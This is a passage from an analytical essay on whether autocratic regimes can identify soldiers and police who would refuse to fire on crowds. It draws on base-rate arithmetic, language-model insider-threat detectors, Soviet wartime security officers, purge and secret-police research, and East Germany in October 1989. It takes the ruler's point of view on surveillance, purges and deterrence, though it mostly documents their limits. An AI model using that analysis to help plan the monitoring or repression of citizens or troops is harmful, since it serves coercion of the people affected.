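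An investigator doing a second check would want to know why a program had flagged someone. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) suggests caution about such explanations. Its finding about one small detector's explanations held up in only one of three retrainings with different random starting points.

To compare these results, the table below assumes that each method would work equally well on 3,000 waverers in a force of 300,000.

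| Method and original outcome | Men flagged | Waverers found | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical test (80% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | 17,250 | 2,400 | 14% |
| Naifeh and colleagues: suicide attempts, top 25% | 75,000 | 2,085 | 3% |
| Paine and colleagues: suicide attempts, top 10% | 30,000 | 1,395 | 5% |
| Rosellini and colleagues: violent crime, top 5%, later sample | 15,000 | 1,515 | 10% |
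| Stoddard and colleagues: on-duty misconduct, top 5% | 15,000 | 660 | 4% |
| *Insight-LLM*: simulated insider threats | 17,042 | 2,905 | 17% |

The hypothetical test that gave such a poor list is still better than any of these models of real soldiers and police, and only the detector working on simulated data beats it. Insiders who steal files also have to use a computer to do it, while a soldier can decide to disobey without leaving any trace.

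### Too few past defections to learn from

Rosellini and colleagues had 5,771 examples of violent soldiers on which to train a model. At the late-1970s rate, attempted desertions by East German border guards would have supplied only about 160 examples in ten years. An army that has never been ordered to fire on a crowd has no examples of soldiers refusing such an order. It could use desertions or disciplinary offences instead, but these may have quite different causes from refusals.

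Personnel records would list most waverers as loyal, because they had never received an order they would refuse. Suppose that 1 percent of a force of 300,000 would refuse to fire on demonstrators, and one unit in 20 receives the order. About 150 men refuse, while the other 2,850 who would have refused are still recorded as loyal. In the data used to train a program on these files, 19 such men would be labelled loyal for every one labelled correctly.

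Removing suspects creates another gap in the evidence, because the regime can't find out whether a man it dismissed would have defected. His dismissal may still be recorded in the training data as a successful detection, and the program will then flag more men like him. To learn how often it was wrong, the regime would have to leave some suspects in place and see what they did. Few security chiefs would want to justify that decision to a ruler.

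The regime's records may also be unreliable. East Germany kept a computer database of officials to help plan their careers. In the early 1980s, the ministry running it classified up to 80 percent of the entries as more or less incorrect, according to *The Partial Effectiveness of Indoctrination in Autocracies* (De Juan, Haass and Pierskalla, 2021). Some errors came from programming mistakes or confusing rules, but officials also had reason to hide awkward facts about their past, and institutions had reason to make their staff look more politically suitable.

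### How East German veterans learned what to say

De Juan and colleagues used this database to study whether military service made officials more loyal. East Germany introduced conscription in 1962, so the researchers could compare men young enough to be called up with men slightly too old. Conscripts received an estimated 600 to 1,000 hours of political education during 18 months of service. The younger men later rose higher in the state hierarchy, which might suggest that this education had made them more loyal.

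Other evidence suggests that many had learned how to appear loyal. In *How dictators try, but ultimately fail, to create loyal bureaucrats*, the same three researchers report that officials who had been conscripted were more likely to join socialist organisations but less likely to volunteer for posts in them, such as treasurer. Veterans expressed stronger socialist convictions than men who had not served in surveys taken before the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989, but weaker ones in surveys taken afterwards. De Juan and colleagues conclude that military service had taught men what socialist interviewers wanted to hear.

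A loyalty test based on stated opinions could be worse than useless if the veterans with the most practice at hiding their views look the most loyal. A language model would be very good at recognising a convincing essay on socialism, but it would have the same trouble as a human examiner because these veterans were very good at writing one.

The survey evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks. The three earlier surveys, from 1983 to early 1989, included questions on feeling close to East Germany and accepting the Marxist-Leninist world view. The later one, from 1991 and 1992, covered incomes, rents, the right to work and whether socialism was a good idea badly carried out. It included only 557 men, while each earlier survey had more than 1,000. Veterans may also have really changed their minds after reunification. The surveys therefore support the idea that soldiers learn to fake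 loyalty, but they do not show how many did so.

### A threshold may not exist in advance

Granovetter stressed that thresholds change with the situation. A man may expect to obey an order and then refuse when he sees his neighbour in the crowd. Before that day, he may have only tendencies that make refusal more or less likely, and no settled threshold for a monitoring program to find.

Suppose that half of the variation in soldiers' thresholds for defecting on the day of an order comes from lasting traits and half from each man's situation that day, and that both follow bell curves. Even if a program measured the lasting traits perfectly, the 3,000 men it flagged as most inclined to defect would include only about 800 of the 3,000 who were readiest to defect that day.

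A common shock that lowers everyone's threshold by the same amount leaves the ranking correct but suddenly creates far more waverers. Suppose their share rises from 1 to 30 percent. The test with 80 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity would flag 82,500 men, and 87 percent of the flags would be correct. But those men would make up more than a quarter of the force, and the ruler could hardly replace them overnight. The test would also miss 18,000 waverers.

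### When a rough ranking is enough

Even if most of the men a test flags are loyal, a ruler may still find it useful for choosing a few reliable companies to guard the palace. He can exclude everyone flagged and give them less sensitive work, such as guarding a warehouse. In the original example, 1 percent of the force is wavering, so a company of 100 men chosen at random has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one waverer. Only about 0.2 percent of the unflagged men are wavering, so a company of 100 chosen from them has a 19 percent chance.

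A rough ranking may also be enough to stop a cascade. In the company of 100 with thresholds from 0 to 99, removing any one of the ten men most ready to defect would stop the cascade at nine defections or fewer. Suppose a program flags five men and has a 22 percent chance of catching each of those ten, the same rate at which the Chicago model caught officers who committed on-duty misconduct. If its errors are independent, it has about a 92 percent chance of catching at least one. Five men chosen at random would include at least one of the ten only 42 percent of the time. This advantage shrinks if soldiers sometimes act before their thresholds are met, as in Macy and Evtushenko's model.

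Some historical evidence suggests that imperfect information is useful to a regime. Steinert (2022) argues in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment* that surveillance in East Germany made the regime less uncertain about whom to repress, so it could imprison fewer people and use quieter methods. His argument concerns political prisoners rather than soldiers, but an army has even more quiet methods, since it can transfer a soldier without giving a reason.

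A regime can also rely less on what soldiers say and more on records and behaviour. Medical and personnel records predicted suicide attempts much better than soldiers' own answers did. In Chicago, Stoddard and colleagues found that the number of past complaints against an officer predicted future misconduct fairly well, even without details of how serious the complaints were. The East German officials who joined organisations but avoided extra work in them may have shown by their behaviour something they hid in surveys, since praising the party is easier than giving up evenings to work for it.

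This seems right, and it makes a rough ranking of soldiers more plausible than a reliable list of future defectors. But the American soldiers had no reason to manipulate their medical records to mislead a model. If an army began promoting men for volunteering as party treasurers, ambitious men who didn't believe in the party would volunteer too. Contacts are harder to fake, since a soldier can't easily choose another brother or erase years of friendship, but they are also harder to interpret. A brother among the demonstrators may make a soldier less willing to shoot, or he may be the reason the soldier has been so careful to prove his loyalty.

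## What happens to those who are flagged, and what fear does to the rest

A security service with a list of flagged soldiers can do anything from talking to them to shooting them. Each response affects the soldier, the comrades who hear about it and any post he leaves. The choice of response matters a great deal when most of the men on the list are loyal. Researchers have often grouped these measures together, but Baturo and Olar note that purges differ from reshuffles, and that it isn't always clear whether moving an official rewards or punishes him.

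### From a talk to an arrest

A flagged soldier or police officer who is given a talk or a course of political education stays in his post, so nobody has to replace him. If he was rightly flagged, he learns that someone has noticed him, and he may become more careful without becoming more loyal. Such a mild response does little to frighten his comrades.

A transfer separates a wavering man from the friends he might persuade and from the post where his refusal would do most harm. But it also puts his new unit at risk, and the danger depends on how many such men arrive. In the hypothetical company whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, only about one man defected. If two men who will defect without waiting for anyone replace two ordinary soldiers, three or four men defect in all. If five such men arrive, nearly everyone defects, so a regime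 that collects its suspects in one remote unit should not depend on that unit.

Breaking up a whole unit goes further than East Germany's regular reshuffling of its border companies. A soldier who hardly knows the men beside him can't count on them to join him in refusing orders, but he also can't count on them in a riot. Loyal members of the old unit also lose their friends through no fault of their own.

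A dismissed man can no longer disobey an order, but he keeps his contacts and has a grievance. His successor also needs time to take control. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) describes how Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 while Musharraf was abroad. The army refused to follow the new chief, and within 17 hours it had taken over the main state buildings and arrested both the new chief and Sharif. A new company commander also has trouble taking control, though on a smaller scale, because he does not yet know which sergeants he can rely on.

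Arresting a man keeps him from coming back, but it can provoke his allies. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* discusses Mohammed bin Nayef, a rival of the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. The authorities arrested bin Nayef in March 2020 and charged him with treason, which cleared bin Salman's path to the throne without provoking the rest of the family to retaliate, as an execution might have.

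Most rulers seem to prefer the milder measures, at least for officers. *Purging Militaries* introduces a dataset of 1,007 military purges, including dismissals and demotions as well as arrests and killings, in 116 authoritarian countries from 1965 to 2005. In most regions, an autocracy had about a one in four chance of purging its military in a given year, but most leaders never arrested, jailed or killed officers in a purge. The data come mainly from news reports, so they would miss nearly all transfers of ordinary soldiers.

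Regimes can also threaten a soldier's family, which puts pressure on him even if he escapes. In August 1941 the Soviet high command issued Order 270, which treated soldiers who surrendered as deserters and allowed the authorities to arrest their families. Commanders had to regularly report the names of captured men and their relatives' addresses. After the Germans captured Stalin's son Yakov, the authorities sent Yakov's wife to a labour camp. A regime can make such a threat without knowing beforehand who is disloyal, and the threat works on every soldier who cares about someone at home.

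### Removing some men and frightening the others

An arrest can prevent defection through both removal and deterrence. Removal works only if the man taken away would have defected. Deterrence changes the behaviour of the men who stay, and it can work even if the regime has never identified a disloyal soldier, as long as those men believe it would catch them.

In the company of 100 with thresholds from 0 to 99, removing the man with threshold 1 leaves only one defection. A replacement whose threshold is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99 has only a 2 percent chance of restoring the full chain of defections. But if fear raises everyone's threshold by one, nobody defects, because even the man most willing to defect now waits for someone else to go first.

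Suppose an order to fire then lowers every threshold by 5. Removing one man no longer helps. The regime would have had to remove the six men with thresholds from 1 to 6 to stop the chain at one defection. Fear would have had to raise everyone's threshold by more than 5 to prevent any defections. Whether fear does that depends on how dangerous refusal still seems on the day.

A regime can remove an officer quietly, but the removal deters other officers only if they know about it. Sudduth notes that Saddam Hussein's regime typically announced the names of officers it suspected of disloyalty and executed them in front of their colleagues. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing high-ranking officers could also deter unrest outside the army, because it shows that the regime can find powerful opponents and get rid of them.

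The Stasi often preferred secrecy. Steinert studied its quieter methods, including "decomposition measures", in which undercover agents harassed a target. This avoided some of the anger that arrests cause, but Steinert points out that hidden repression deters less because onlookers may not realise that the state has punished anyone.

An established reputation may allow a regime to frighten people with less violence. Mehrl and Choulis (2023), in *Secret Police Organizations and State Repression*, found that secret police were associated with more physical repression when they still had to build a reputation, but that older, more established organisations were not. This may be because people remember what happened to others and stay quiet, or because the older organisations had already jailed or killed their most determined opponents.

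To separate the effect of removing suspects from the effect of fear, researchers would need to compare units where the regime secretly removed suspects with units where it announced surveillance but removed nobody. The Red Army's records from the Second World War provide a rough substitute for such an experiment.

### Soviet security officers at the front

In *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War*, Lyall and Zhukov (2025) studied what happened when Soviet divisions had more security officers, using data on 1,048 divisions from June 1941 to May 1945. These officers belonged to the secret police's Special Sections and later to the counterintelligence service SMERSH. They could detain and punish deserters without a military tribunal, and from September 1941 they also commanded "blocking companies", which patrolled behind the lines to stop men from fleeing.

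Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation, had compiled the service histories of secret police officers. From these, Lyall and Zhukov identified 25,079 who had served in the army's security sections and worked out which division each belonged to in which month. The average division had ten at a time, or one for every 1,376 troops, though one division had 243. The count leaves out political officers and the ordinary soldiers in the blocking companies. It measures how many secret police officers were present, and Lyall and Zhukov assume that more of them meant closer monitoring and harsher enforcement.

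The secret police sent more officers where they expected men to run, so a simple comparison of divisions would be misleading. According to the study's *Appendices*, infantry divisions had more of these officers than armoured ones, as did divisions with fewer ethnic Russians or older soldiers. Lyall and Zhukov therefore gave every division, battle and month its own baseline, in effect comparing each division with itself at times when it had more or fewer security officers. They also adjusted for the soldiers' average age, ethnicity and home areas.

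Lyall and Zhukov estimate that doubling the number of officers lowered the missing share of a division's monthly losses by 1.4 percentage points. The share taken prisoner fell by 0.2 points and the share who deserted by 0.06. The share killed rose by about half a point, and the share of soldiers who received medals for bravery fell by about a third of a point. By their calculation, an average division had roughly two fewer missing men and three more deaths a month.

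The increase in deaths is less certain than it sounds, because deaths were measured as a share of losses, and that share can rise just because fewer men went missing. In an average division, 39.6 percent of monthly losses were deaths and 12 percent were missing men. If the missing fell to 10.6 percent and the numbers in every other category stayed the same, deaths would rise to about 40.2 percent of losses with no additional deaths, which is as large as the reported increase. The Soviet data also show no clear change in the share of wounded, although they include only men discharged because of their wounds.

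The number of soldiers listed as missing is also an imperfect measure of disloyalty. Soviet commanders often listed captured men as missing, and a senior defence ministry official later said that about 4.5 million of the more than five million missing had been prisoners. Some had surrendered willingly, but others had run out of ammunition. Recorded desertion was rare, at about one man per division per month.

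To test whether the pattern was due to chance, Lyall and Zhukov randomly reassigned the security officers to divisions 10,000 times. None of these reassignments produced associations as large as the real ones for missing men, desertions or deaths. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but something else may have changed in a division at the same time. A capable new commander, for instance, might have restored order and also obtained more security officers.

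They also compared two similar divisions that fought side by side near Leningrad in 1941. The 168th had 57 security officers and the 90th had one. In October, prisoners made up 3.7 percent of the 168th's recorded losses and 20.2 percent of the 90th's. Deaths made up 33.9 percent of losses in the 168th and 18.9 percent in the 90th, while the share of missing men was almost the same. An officer of the 168th recalled that roadside checkpoints had stopped groups of deserters and sent them back to the front. But the deaths of three commanders in three months could also explain why the 90th did worse.

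These security officers both identified disloyal soldiers and punished them, so the study cannot separate the effect of watching from the effect of punishment. The checkpoints also physically blocked escape and returned men to their units, which makes the effect of watching even harder to isolate. If the officers had worked mainly by removing unreliable men, divisions with more security officers should have recorded a higher share of losses through punishment. The records show no clear difference of this kind, which suggests that removal was not the main mechanism. But some executions may have gone unrecorded, and frightened men commit fewer punishable offences.

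Deterrence also seems to have taken time. The *Appendices* show that in late 1941, and again after Stalin ordered harsher measures in July 1942, divisions with more security officers at first had more missing men and fewer deaths, then fewer missing men and more deaths. Perhaps soldiers had to see the threats carried out before they believed them. A ruler who sends security officers into the barracks a week before an expected uprising may therefore be too late to deter defection.

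Evidence from other wars supports the finding that coercion harms the armies that use it. Lyall and Zhukov examined 526 land battles between 1939 and 2011. Armies with blocking detachments had fewer missing men but more dead and wounded, and they lost a larger share of their initial strength. They also inflicted fewer losses on the enemy for each loss of their own. About 28 percent of the countries that used such detachments won their wars, compared with 37 percent of those that did not. Lyall and Zhukov caution that the detachments may not have caused this difference, since armies that are already losing may turn to coercion.

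### Soldiers who had grown up near the arrests

In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) asked whether repression before the war affected how Soviet soldiers fought. They reasoned that a man who had seen the state arrest his neighbours might be less willing to fight for it, but also more convinced that it would punish him if he didn't.

In their model, *w* is a soldier's own willingness to fight, *r* is the repression he has experienced and *o* is the effort his commanders order. He chooses his effort *e* to make the following sum as small as possible:

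(*e* − (*w* − *αr*))² + *δr*(*o* − *e*)²

*α* measures how much repression alienates him and *δ* how much it frightens him. The second term, his expected punishment, applies only if he does less than his orders require. Suppose *o* is 10 and *α*, *δ* and *r* are all 1. A reluctant man with *w* = 2 would make an effort of 2 without repression, but fear raises it to 5.5. A keen man with *w* = 12 drops from 12 to 11, because he was in no danger of punishment and repression only alienates him.

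Rozenas and colleagues tested this by reconstructing the wartime careers of almost 12 million soldiers from 106 million personnel records. They measured each man's exposure to repression by counting political arrests within 10 kilometres of his birthplace. They argue that the location of arrests within a small area was largely arbitrary, so they compared men born in the same 25-by-25-kilometre square. They also compared men born on opposite sides of regional borders where the security police had been much more zealous in one region than in the other.

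In the first comparison, going from no nearby arrests to 32 raised a soldier's chance of death or injury by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of about 21 percent. It lowered his chance of going missing, being captured, deserting or being punished by about 0.4 points, and his chance of receiving a medal for bravery by 0.7 points, from an average of 18 percent. In the border comparison, the effects were larger, at 6.3, 1.8 and 3.1 points respectively.

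The decline in shirking is statistically the weakest of these results and came mainly from fewer men being recorded as missing. Desertion, defection and treason combined, which involved only 0.2 percent of soldiers, rose very slightly under one method and showed no clear difference under the other. The records are therefore stronger evidence that fear reduced initiative than that it prevented men from changing sides.

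Officials might also have sent men from suspect areas to more dangerous posts and denied them medals. Rozenas and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because unit commanders did not know how many people the secret police had arrested in a soldier's home district. The differences also appeared among men serving in the same unit at the same time.

### Do purges provoke coups, and do secret police prevent them?

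Removing generals is riskier than removing privates, because generals can retaliate. In *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, Bove and Rivera (2015) studied 114 autocracies from 1950 to 2004, a period with 134 coups, and found that coups were more likely where rulers purged. They argue that purges make people around the ruler fear they will be next, and some conclude that a coup is safer than waiting.

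Their measure of purges is rough, however, because it counts jailings and executions but not dismissals, and it includes opponents outside the regime. They also counted only successful coups, so their results would not fully reflect the effect of a purge that turned a likely success into a failed attempt.

A more basic problem is that rulers choose when to purge. If they do so after hearing of a plot, purges will appear to cause coups that were already on the way. Sudduth argues that the opposite is more common, and that rulers purge when officers are temporarily too weak to respond. Suppose the officers' chance of a successful coup is *p*₁ now and would be *p*₂ later, and that a purge of strength *c* cuts the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers will strike at once if waiting would leave them with a worse chance, so the strongest purge the ruler can carry out safely is

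*c* = *p*₂/*p*₁ − 1

If *p*₁ is 0.2 and *p*₂ is 0.5, he can purge up to a strength of 1.5, which lowers the later chance to 0.2. If both are 0.5, any purge provokes a coup. Sudduth's data on 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003 support the argument. In particular, leaders who have just taken power in a coup tend to purge, because few officers are then ready to attempt another. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews 2023) also examines whom dictators purge after taking power in a coup.

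Bove and Rivera's figures may understate the danger of purging at a bad time if rulers mostly purge in safe periods, but they overstate it if rulers mostly purge in response to plots. Rulers probably do both, so the average effect of a purge remains uncertain. But coups have followed dismissals within hours or days, as in Pakistan, so there is little doubt that a purge can set one off.

Secret police seem to have the opposite effect. In *The Shield & Sword of the State*, Choulis (2021) assembled data on secret police in autocracies since the Second World War. Coup attempts took place in 6.1 percent of the 4,412 country-years (one country in one year) in his sample. Regimes with secret police were 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points less likely to face an attempt in a given year, depending on which other factors he controlled for. This is a large reduction given how rare attempts are, and it resembles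 what Matthews found for political officers.

Choulis attributes it partly to informants, who make it hard to recruit fellow plotters without being discovered, and partly to officers' fear of interrogation and ruined careers. His data cannot show how much each contributes, because they record only whether a secret police force existed, so a force with a few hundred informants counts the same as one with hundreds of thousands. In *Preventing Dissent*, Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024) found that secret police are also associated with fewer protests, and they too point to both intelligence and fear.

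Reverse causation is a problem here, as it is for political officers, because well-organised regimes and frightened rulers may both be more likely to have a secret police force. Choulis adjusted for wealth, unrest, military spending and rival armed forces, but a ruler's fear is difficult to measure.

A ruler might reasonably conclude from these studies that he should watch his officers closely and remove few of them. Secret police can stop a plot before it grows, while an open purge of powerful men gives their friends a reason to act quickly. But this conclusion relies on comparing attempted coups in one study with successful coups in another, and neither study covers ordinary soldiers, who can defect by refusing orders but not by seizing the capital.

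### Loyal men punished, and warnings withheld

A wrongful removal can make defection more likely. Suppose the regime removes the man with threshold 1 from the company of 100, and his best friend is so angry that his own threshold falls from 40 to 1. The friend takes the removed man's place in the sequence, and 40 men defect instead of one.

There would be many such friends if the list were inaccurate. If the regime dismissed all 17,250 men the hypothetical test flagged in a force of 300,000, a company of 100 would lose about six men on average. Five of them would have been loyal, and their comrades would often know it.

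Punishing loyal men also weakens the reason to be loyal. Under the same test, staying loyal lowers a soldier's chance of being flagged from 80 to 5 percent. If a nervous regime flags half of all loyal men, staying loyal lowers that chance only to 50 percent. Once loyalty offers so little protection, a soldier may feel safer deserting.

Stalin accepted errors on a far larger scale. Rozenas and colleagues cite his remark that the goal was achieved even if only five percent of those killed were really enemies. Yet soldiers from the places where his police had arrested the most people before the war seem to have shirked slightly less. This is probably because the arrests had taught them how ruthless the state was, and because punishment at the front depended more on what a soldier did than the arrests had, so running away greatly increased his risk. Fear may therefore work better when a regime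 punishes acts that everyone can see than when it punishes suspected opinions.

Fear also deprives the ruler of information. Bove and Rivera quote the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who argued that the more criticism a dictator stifles, "the less he knows how much support he really has". Steady punishment may thus make the regime less accurate in choosing whom to flag next.

The most useful warning a ruler could receive is a commander's admission that his men will not fire. But a commander who admits this risks being asked why he let it happen, and if the ruler dismisses the first one who does, the others will probably promise obedience even if their men would refuse. Suppose three of a ruler's ten companies would refuse, and he needs two to send to the square. If all ten commanders are honest, he can choose two willing companies. If they all promise obedience and he chooses at random, he has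 a 53 percent chance of sending at least one that will refuse.

Near Leningrad, the commander of the 168th Division ordered counterattacks without artillery preparation, even when guns were available and his subordinates thought the preparation necessary. The division went on attacking despite these sound objections, though the episode does not prove that fear of the security officers was the reason. Purges can also make an army less competent. In *Double-Edged Swords*, Sudduth (2026) warns that a leader who fires his top generals may be undermining his own military.

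### From the front line to the square

Neither of the Soviet studies covers soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd. A soldier who runs from the front mostly wants to live, while one who refuses to shoot demonstrators may be in little physical danger until he refuses. He may also share their opinions or have relatives among them. The alienation that Rozenas and colleagues describe should therefore matter more to a soldier facing demonstrators, because the state is asking him to do to other people what it once did to his neighbours.

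The timing of punishment also differs. Near Leningrad, a security officer could shoot a deserter the same day, regardless of who later won the war. A soldier in the capital may expect a trial next month, which will take place only if the regime survives. Suppose he rates how bad firing would be for him at 4 and the punishment for refusing at 10. He obeys as long as he thinks the regime has more than a 40 percent chance of surviving. Each defection he sees may lower his estimate, so the threat weakens as more men defect. It should work best against the first few men to refuse, whom the regime most needs to stop.

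A ruler could put security officers directly behind the troops, as Stalin did, so that punishment would be immediate. But those officers would have to be willing to shoot their own soldiers in front of the crowd. Escape routes are also harder to block in a city, where a soldier can take off his uniform in a stairwell.

Some of the Soviet evidence probably applies to troops facing demonstrators. Fear can make reluctant men do the minimum, which may mean standing in line and firing over people's heads. A monitor would find it hard to tell whether they were missing on purpose. Frightened officers may also wait for explicit orders when the crowd breaks through somewhere unexpected. Waiting would help demonstrators get past them, and the same caution might also keep a nervous lieutenant from ordering his men to shoot without instructions from above.

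## When the warnings arrived and the forces still gave way

In October 1989, East Germany's leaders had to decide whether to use soldiers and police against crowds of their own citizens. The Stasi had informants throughout those forces, so that autumn is a good test of whether dense monitoring keeps men reliable when a shock hits all of them at once. Many Stasi reports survive, and their dates and distribution lists help show who knew what and when.

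The Bundesarchiv's *„Keine Gewalt!“* ("No violence!") recounts how thousands of East Germans occupied West German embassies in the late summer to force their way out of the country. In early October, trains carried refugees from Prague to West Germany through Dresden, where security forces clashed violently with others who wanted to leave. On 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, police broke up demonstrations across the country.

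### Warnings about the regime's supporters

The earliest warning came from the workers' militia (Kampfgruppen), a part-time force the state had created after the June 1953 uprising as a kind of civil-war army. Most of its roughly 200,000 members belonged to the ruling party, the SED. In early 1989, many militia members objected to training for street fighting, according to Stasi Mediathek's *Einschätzung der Kampfkraft und Einsatzbereitschaft der Kampfgruppen der Arbeiterklasse*, a Stasi assessment of the militia's readiness with the archive's commentary. Some resigned, and the state had to drop the training plan. In the first days of October, it used the militia only sporadically.

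This was a sensible response, because the regime could rely less on the whole force without knowing which men were unwilling. But that left more of the work to the police and the army.

Other warnings concerned loyal citizens in general. In *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, an edition of the Stasi's reports to the leadership, Münkel (2024) cites an 11 September report that SED members hardly differed any more from people outside the party. If so, party membership was becoming a less reliable sign of loyalty. In another September report, the Stasi described the regime's supporters as worried and hardly willing to contradict its critics. Stasi Mediathek suggests that these unnamed supporters included the more intelligent Stasi officers.

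### Leipzig on 9 October

Leipzig's police were still using force a week before they withdrew. On 2 October, up to 20,000 people marched there and pushed through a police line. Police with helmets, shields, batons and dogs attacked them further on, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989*. Five days later, the police used batons, dogs and a water cannon on a crowd of just over 4,000, according to the museum's *October 7, 1989*.

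The leadership expected the next Monday demonstration to be larger and prepared to stop it. On the morning of 8 October, the party leader, Erich Honecker, told the regional party chiefs to prevent further "riots" from the outset. Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, forwarded this to his regional offices (Stasi Mediathek's *Fernschreiben des Generalsekretärs Honecker an die SED-Bezirksleitungen*). Mielke also ordered all his staff to be fully ready for duty and carry their pistols, and wanted reserves available for "offensive measures". The regime kept the army in the background in Leipzig, even though police commanders had estimated on 6 October that up to 50,000 people might come, according to Chronik der Mauer, a website on the history of the Berlin Wall.

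The party also mobilised loyal civilians. An account published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, quotes a coded telex from the Leipzig party to Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security. The Leipzig party planned to assemble 5,000 members of the party, its youth organisation and the trade unions outside the Nikolaikirche, where the demonstrations usually began, and to have 2,000 activists take seats inside as soon as the church opened.

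On the morning of 9 October 1989, superiors told riot police in Leipzig that a peaceful outcome was unlikely, according to the policemen's later statements in German History in Documents and Images. Hospitals set up extra beds. Some 70,000 people came that evening, facing about 8,000 security forces. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* reports that the Leipzig police chief suggested a retreat because the crowd was so large, and that Honecker could not be reached. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, from an exhibition on the revolution, no order to intervene came from Berlin and the forces withdrew.

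None of these accounts describes defection spreading through the ranks that evening. The 8,000 men had turned up although many expected violence, and they left when their commanders pulled them back. The regime lost control of the street without a large part of its forces refusing an order. People elsewhere, presumably including soldiers and police, soon learned from West German television that 70,000 demonstrators had faced the security forces unharmed.

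### A warning that came a day late

The Stasi's Main Department I, which watched the army and border troops, compiled a report on their mood from informants' accounts. It is dated 10 October, the day after the forces withdrew in Leipzig. According to the archive's summary in Stasi Mediathek's *Stimmungs- und Meinungsbild unter Angehörigen und Zivilbeschäftigten der NVA und der GT/DDR*, soldiers doubted that the state should use army units against demonstrators and thought it should talk to peaceful ones instead. They criticised the official media as irresponsible and ignorant. Many said the country needed changes.

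These doubts were strongest among men who had been in Dresden, including some in leading positions. Army companies had served there as a kind of auxiliary police. This suggests that the experience changed some soldiers' minds, in which case even a perfect assessment in September would have missed their doubts. But Dresden may only have made men more willing to say what they had long believed. The summary gives no figures for how many men had doubts or how many would have refused an order.

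The leadership had received a much more favourable account of the same operation. A Stasi report on the refugee trains, quoted by Münkel, praised the security forces' "high discipline" and self-sacrificing conduct. Both reports may be accurate, since a soldier can link arms with his comrades all night and decide afterwards not to do it again. But a ruler who read only the favourable one would have thought his forces more dependable than they were.

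The surviving copy of the mood report comes from the secretariat of Gerhard Neiber, one of Mielke's deputies. It is unclear whether anyone in the party leadership saw it. In any case, the Stasi could not have investigated or transferred the doubters in a single day, and the demonstration that mattered most had already taken place. The security forces did hold back a week later, when 120,000 people marched in Leipzig, but Stasi Mediathek links this to talks between SED officials, opposition spokesmen and church representatives.

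### How many men refused?

The best figures are for the militia. A Stasi report on its attitudes is dated 15 October, and the fuller assessment followed on the 23rd. The state had put 8,162 militiamen on alert around the anniversary, leaving out four districts, and sent 2,272 of them directly against demonstrators. The Stasi counted 346 men who refused the order to deploy, 336 who resigned from the militia and 149 who left the party.

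| District | Resigned from the militia | Refused to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Karl-Marx-Stadt | 230 | 28 |
| Magdeburg | 47 | 208 |
| Leipzig | 16 | 85 |
| All others | 43 | 25 |
| Total | 336 | 346 |

About 4 percent of the men on alert refused. If all 346 who refused had been ordered to confront demonstrators, and the 2,272 were those who obeyed, about 13 percent of the men who received such an order refused it. These men were volunteers, mostly party members, and the party had presumably thought them more reliable than the average citizen. Many said they did not want to act against "colleagues".

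Nearly all the refusals came from Magdeburg, Leipzig and Karl-Marx-Stadt, the districts that used the most militiamen and put them in direct contact with demonstrators. The Stasi warned against reading the low numbers in other districts as a sign of loyalty, because those districts had used only selected men, sent them on patrol or kept them in reserve.

Before giving these numbers, the assessment said most of the deployed militiamen had shown a high degree of readiness and stood firmly behind the party. This was probably true, but it also made the bad news easier to deliver. The assessment attributed the waverers' attitudes to the enemy's ideological influence, a more comfortable explanation than the one the men gave.

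Militiamen's public statements were even less informative. On 6 October, the local party newspaper, the *Leipziger Volkszeitung*, printed a letter in which a militia commander said that his men would defend socialism, if necessary, with weapons in their hands. The party had arranged the letter to frighten demonstrators. Within about two weeks, the Stasi had counted 85 refusals in the Leipzig district.

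The state seems to have responded mildly to those who refused or resigned. A Stasi file from Leipzig contains notes of talks with members of a militia platoon at the city's sports college who had left the party or the militia that October (Archivportal-D's *Einschätzungen der politisch-operativen Lage im 238. Kampfgruppenzug "Ernst Grube"*). The contents list of another file shows that the party's disciplinary bodies also reported refusals (Archivportal-D's *Informationen von Parteikontrollkommissionen an die Bezirkskontrollkommission*). A part-time militiaman had a civilian job to return to, and punishing hundreds of workers that month might have led more people to protest.

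Refusals among the barracked riot police were rarer, with 64 known cases, less than half a percent of the force. The true number may be higher, because a man can avoid hitting people without openly refusing, and a sympathetic officer may not report him. Even so, these records show far fewer open refusals than one would expect from Dworschak's review, which describes large-scale defections in East Germany.

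### Explaining the withdrawal

If doubts were widespread, the Stasi could not have solved the problem by removing the doubters. Main Department I handled 371 formal cases in 1988. If the soldiers and civilian employees it monitored had refused orders at the militia's rate of 4 percent, there would have been about 12,000 refusers, more than 30 years' work at that pace. Soldiers may have been more obedient than militiamen, who were part-timers living among the people they were supposed to disperse. But even a tenth as many refusers would have far exceeded the department's capacity.

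This explains why the Stasi could not have repaired the forces in October, but not why commanders pulled them back on the 9th, because most were still obeying. The lack of an order from Berlin explains that decision more directly. Honecker's telex of the day before gave a general aim but no instructions for a crowd of 70,000, so a local commander who attacked it would have been responsible for the consequences.

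The missing order may have been partly due to fear of refusals. The regime had already dropped riot training for the militia and kept the army in the background, so it had some sense of the risk. But leaders may also have wanted to avoid a massacre, or failed to decide. Krenz, who replaced Honecker on 18 October, later said he had never wanted to use force, though by then he had an interest in saying so. An instruction that the Leipzig Stasi received on 16 October still mentioned the possibility of violence after public appeals, so it seems unlikely that the leadership had firmly ruled out force a week earlier.

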